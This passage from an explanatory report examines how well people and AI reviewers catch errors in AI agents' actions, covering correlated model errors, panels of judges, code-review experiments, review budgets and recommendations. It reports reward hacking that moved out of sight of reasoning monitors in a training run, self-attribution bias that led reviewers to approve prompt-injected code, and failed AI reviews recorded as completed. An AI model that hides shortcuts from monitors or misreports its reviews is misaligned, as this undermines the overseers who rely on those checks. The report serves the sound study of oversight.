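Another difference is that thousands of copies of one model may be working at the same time. When a nurse misreads a label, one patient is usually at risk, but if a model tends to confuse American and European dates, every copy will tend to do so. Repetition also gives people more chances to notice. If the same mistake turns up in ten places and a reviewer has a separate 30% chance of spotting it each time, the chance of spotting it at least once is 97%. Once the mistake is spotted, people can search for the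 other cases. Repetition doesn't help if the reviewer can't recognise the mistake.

Organisations can also test AI systems far more thoroughly than they can test staff. It took an average of 214 planted images to score one airport screener reliably. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), each of ten AI reviewers judged 2,180 pieces of code. A company could repeat the test whenever it changed models. This is the most hopeful difference between agents and nurses, although the usefulness of the results still depends on whether the planted errors resemble the ones that matter.

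### Whether an AI reviewer is an independent check

If people miss most of an agent's dangerous commands, the obvious remedy is to have another AI system check the commands first. How much this helps depends on the second system's accuracy and on how often it misses the same errors as the agent.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models judging the same statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors (zero if the errors are unrelated). Then:

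- share of false statements that both accept = *p₁p₂* + *ρ* × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) × *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

The first term is the product rule, and the second corrects for dependence. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false statements. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept 4%. Both would accept 9.8% if the correlation were 0.36, and 8.2% if it were 0.26.

Those two correlations are the study's averages, the first for pairs of models from the same family, such as two versions of Meta's Llama, and the second for pairs from different families. A reviewer from a different company does miss different errors to some extent, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another way of reading the models' verdicts, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would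 gain more from testing particular pairs than from picking a different brand. On average, the second model disagreed with about two fifths of the better model's errors and shared the rest.

The study used simple classifiers to read these verdicts from the internal activity of 15 models with openly available weights. Agents take actions instead of judging single statements, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

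#### Panels of AI reviewers

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than the number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* is the number of judges and *φ* the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

- effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

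The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Keeping only the best judge from each model family made the panel slightly less independent, and so did asking the models to reason step by step.

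Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth four to six votes on the same material, but the comparison favours people because the study counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their answer counted as correct, and any model that read the sentence correctly was marked wrong.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models made more strongly correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem with voting. On its benchmark, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but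 voting couldn't reliably identify it.

Results for pairs can also make larger panels look safer than they are. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found some open-ended maths and programming problems that all of them got wrong. Estimates based on the correlations between pairs understated how often this happened by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. There were almost no multiple-choice questions that every model got wrong. A reviewer who chooses between "approve" and "refuse" also has few options, so somebody on a large panel will usually be right. The organisation's difficulty is then knowing whom to believe, as in the Colombian test.

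#### AI models reviewing code

Judging a sentence is only loosely related to reviewing an agent's work. Several 2026 experiments on code are more closely related, and their results vary as much as those of the hospital studies.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) compared models' reviews of their own drafts with their reviews of another model's. GPT-5.5's drafts solved 71.6% of the problems. That rose to 84.5% after GPT-5.5 reviewed its own work and to 89.7% after Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed it, so self-review fixed a net total of about 45% of the failures and Claude's review about 64%. When Claude wrote the drafts, review didn't help. Some reviews did harm because the reviewer replaced a working draft with one that failed. Claude may have been the better reviewer of GPT-5.5's work because it was better at these problems, rather than because it made different mistakes.

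Bias is a separate reason not to let a model approve its own actions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated actions as safer and more correct when they attributed those actions to themselves. In one test, the bias made models five times as likely to approve code changes made after a prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The bias was strongest when a model judged something it had just produced, so labelling the work as someone else's may not remove the bias.

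The ten reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* did much worse. For each of ten models, the experiment paired 109 wrong pieces of code with correct ones that the same model had written for the same requests. Lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. Strict ones, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. No reviewer's rejection rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for wrong code than for correct code, so the strict reviewers were mostly rejecting more code whether it was right or wrong.

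By contrast, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an agent that reviewed 157 faulty programs and 143 correct ones. It accepted none of the faulty programs, but it also rejected 26 of the correct ones (18%). The agent could run code and did so in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of those, however, it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. This resembles re-performance, but without comparing the new result with the original's, and running a new program can't show whether the original works.

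The results of these two experiments probably differ mostly because the errors were of different types. The 157 faulty programs were answers to short, clearly stated problems, so a capable reviewer could work out what each program should do. The BOBA errors came from mistaken assumptions, and a reviewer with the same information as the author may well make the same assumptions. Giving the reviewer information that the author lacked, such as the customer's original request or the live state of a database, might help more than changing the model.

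AI reviewers also seldom look for new evidence unless someone makes them. In the experiment that included the Selenium task, reading and searching made up three quarters of the reviewers' activity, and running code made up only 8%.

An AI review that failed can be recorded as completed, just as a person can sign for a second check without doing it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), 14 review sessions crashed, timed out or produced unreadable output, but were initially counted as reviews that found no errors. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar fault, in which software could record a cancelled review as completed. Researchers found both problems because they looked for them.

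#### A person after the AI reviewer

A second checker has to be good at the task as well as make different errors from the first. In Anthropic's test, the errors of the human testers and the automated check were only weakly correlated, unlike those of pairs of models, at about 0.09 when calculated from the published counts. The testers still added little, mainly because they refused few commands of any kind.

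People may be more useful where they have information that no model has. The person who asked for the work can tell when a plan is not what they meant, even if it is technically sound. For example, if an agent sorts photographs by date when the owner wanted them sorted by family, an AI reviewer may have no way to detect the mistake.

### When the work adapts to the review

Brown and colleagues found that experienced loan officers at the Swiss banks they studied, when they expected a review, inflated the answers that credit officers hardly ever corrected. AI agents don't have careers to protect, but training can lead them to behave similarly.

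Companies train many models by rewarding answers that score well on an automatic test. A model may then learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that is about to take a shortcut often mentions it there. Developers may be tempted to penalise such remarks.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did so. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones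 roughly quadrupled.

Someone who read all the reasoning and noticed every mention of a shortcut would have caught 88.8% of the shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end. Counting the mentions would have made the problem appear to be shrinking.

In a similar run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. It was still one small run, and Google didn't use it to build any product. Google gives the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

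In both cases, pressure on the part of the work that reviewers could see left the bad behaviour in a part they couldn't, but the mechanisms differ. Loan officers knew about the review and had a financial reason to get around it. In Google's run, training reinforced whatever reasoning escaped the penalty, which could happen without the model intending to hide anything.

Approval prompts can have this effect if a company uses the approvals and refusals as training data. Refusing a command doesn't retrain the agent by itself. With that training, the agent could learn to do better work, but also to write explanations that get bad work approved. A company can reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of training and using them only to measure what the agent does.

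### A review budget

The number of errors reviewers catch also depends on how they divide their time among the actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of which are bad, and one person has 10,000 seconds (about two and three quarter hours) to review them all.

| Policy | Actions reviewed | Time on each | Bad actions among them | Detection rate | Bad actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
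| Review everything | 1,000 | 10 seconds | 10 | 30% | 3.0 |
| Review flagged actions | 100 | 100 seconds | 8 | 70% | 5.6 |

These figures are invented for illustration. Both policies take the same time, but the second catches nearly twice as many bad actions, even though two bad actions never reach the reviewer.

The advantage depends on the flags. If the 100 flagged actions contain *n* bad ones, the reviewer catches 0.7 × *n*, which exceeds 3 only when *n* is more than about 4.3. A random selection of 100 would contain one bad action on average, so the flagging system has to do more than four times as well as chance. In general, reviewing only flagged actions catches more when:

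- share of bad actions flagged × detection rate with more time > detection rate with less time

With measured rates of 13.6% for approval prompts and 39% for finished code, the break-even falls only slightly, to about 3.5 bad actions. Those rates come from very different tasks, so this calculation is a check on the reasoning and not a forecast.

It is less certain whether a flagging system can reach the break-even. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to take statements that two models had both accepted and rank them by how likely they were to be false. On simple factual statements, the top tenth of the ranking contained 78% of the false ones, close to the eight out of ten in the example. But when given one false and one true statement, the detector ranked the false one higher only about 65% of the time on new kinds of material, compared with 82% on the kinds it had learned from.

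To apply those percentages to the example, we assume that the scores of good and bad actions follow bell curves of equal width. At 82%, about five of the ten bad actions would be among the top 100, and the reviewer would catch about 3.5. At 65%, about two would be among the top 100, and the reviewer would catch 1.6, roughly half as many as they would catch by skimming everything. A company that starts using an agent for a new kind of work should therefore not assume that its old flags still help.

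False alarms can also use up the person's time for review. If a strict reviewer from the BOBA experiment behaved the same way here, it would flag between 400 and 575 of the 990 harmless actions. The person would then have 17 to 24 seconds for each flagged action instead of 100.

Someone would also have to review a random sample of the unflagged actions, as Utah's prescribing pilot does in its last stage, to estimate how many bad actions the flags had missed. A small sample would take a long time to give a good estimate. If 2 of the 900 unflagged actions are bad, a daily sample of 10 will include a bad one about once every 45 days. The calculation also treats all bad actions as equally harmful, but a reviewer should look at a command that could destroy a customer database even if it is unlikely to be wrong.

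### Recommendations

The table marks each recommendation as tested on agents or inferred from other evidence. "Tested" means someone has measured the effect with AI agents or their underlying models, but the result may still be uncertain.

| Recommendation | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Have software block clearly dangerous actions before a person sees them | Tested on agents | It blocked 89% of the commands in Anthropic's test |
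| Have a different model review the work | Tested on agents | It fixed more failures than self-review for GPT-5.5, but review didn't help with Claude's drafts |
| Don't penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning | Tested in one training run | Google's shortcut finding |
| Measure reviewers with planted errors | Tested on agents | Planted commands and faulty code gave detection rates for people and AI reviewers |
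| Run the work as submitted before approving it | Partly tested | Programmers who exposed a defect usually fixed it |
| Spend human time on flagged actions and a random sample | Inferred | The budget above, and flagging tests on factual statements |
| Show the original request and the evidence before the agent's explanation | Inferred | Priming in hospitals |
| Name the details to compare in the approval prompt | Inferred | The chemotherapy checklist |
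| Delay irreversible actions and compare results with a separate record | Inferred | The Revlon payment and the $81 trillion entry |
| Plant errors to keep people attentive | Inferred | Laboratory searches |

The evidence for running the work is stronger than its label suggests. Programmers fixed about three quarters of the silent defects they exposed with a test or other evidence, and hardly any of the rest. Better programmers may run better tests, so the comparison doesn't show that requiring a test would close the whole gap. The instruction also has to specify which version to run, because one reviewing agent ran only its own corrected programs.

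Changing what reviewers see is less certain to help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new display didn't help people recognise more wrong answers. But it still presented the agent's own account, so their study didn't test whether people do better when they look at the evidence first. Until someone runs that experiment, a company should test a new display before relying on it as a safeguard.

For the most dangerous commands, a company could combine a specific prompt with re-performance. Before showing the command, the software would ask the reviewer to read the original request and type the name of the database that should change. It would then compare that name with the one in the command. The reviewer can't just agree with a name they haven't seen, and the extra step takes a few seconds. This check would not help if the request named the wrong database, and people would probably resent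 it if it appeared hundreds of times a day, so it suits only a short list of commands.

Most of the inferred recommendations are easy to test, because a company can plant harmless copies of dangerous commands and compare two versions of a prompt. About 100 planted commands would usually be enough to estimate a team's overall detection rate to within ten percentage points. Because detection varies so much with the type of error, the company would need about 100 of each type for which it wants a separate estimate.
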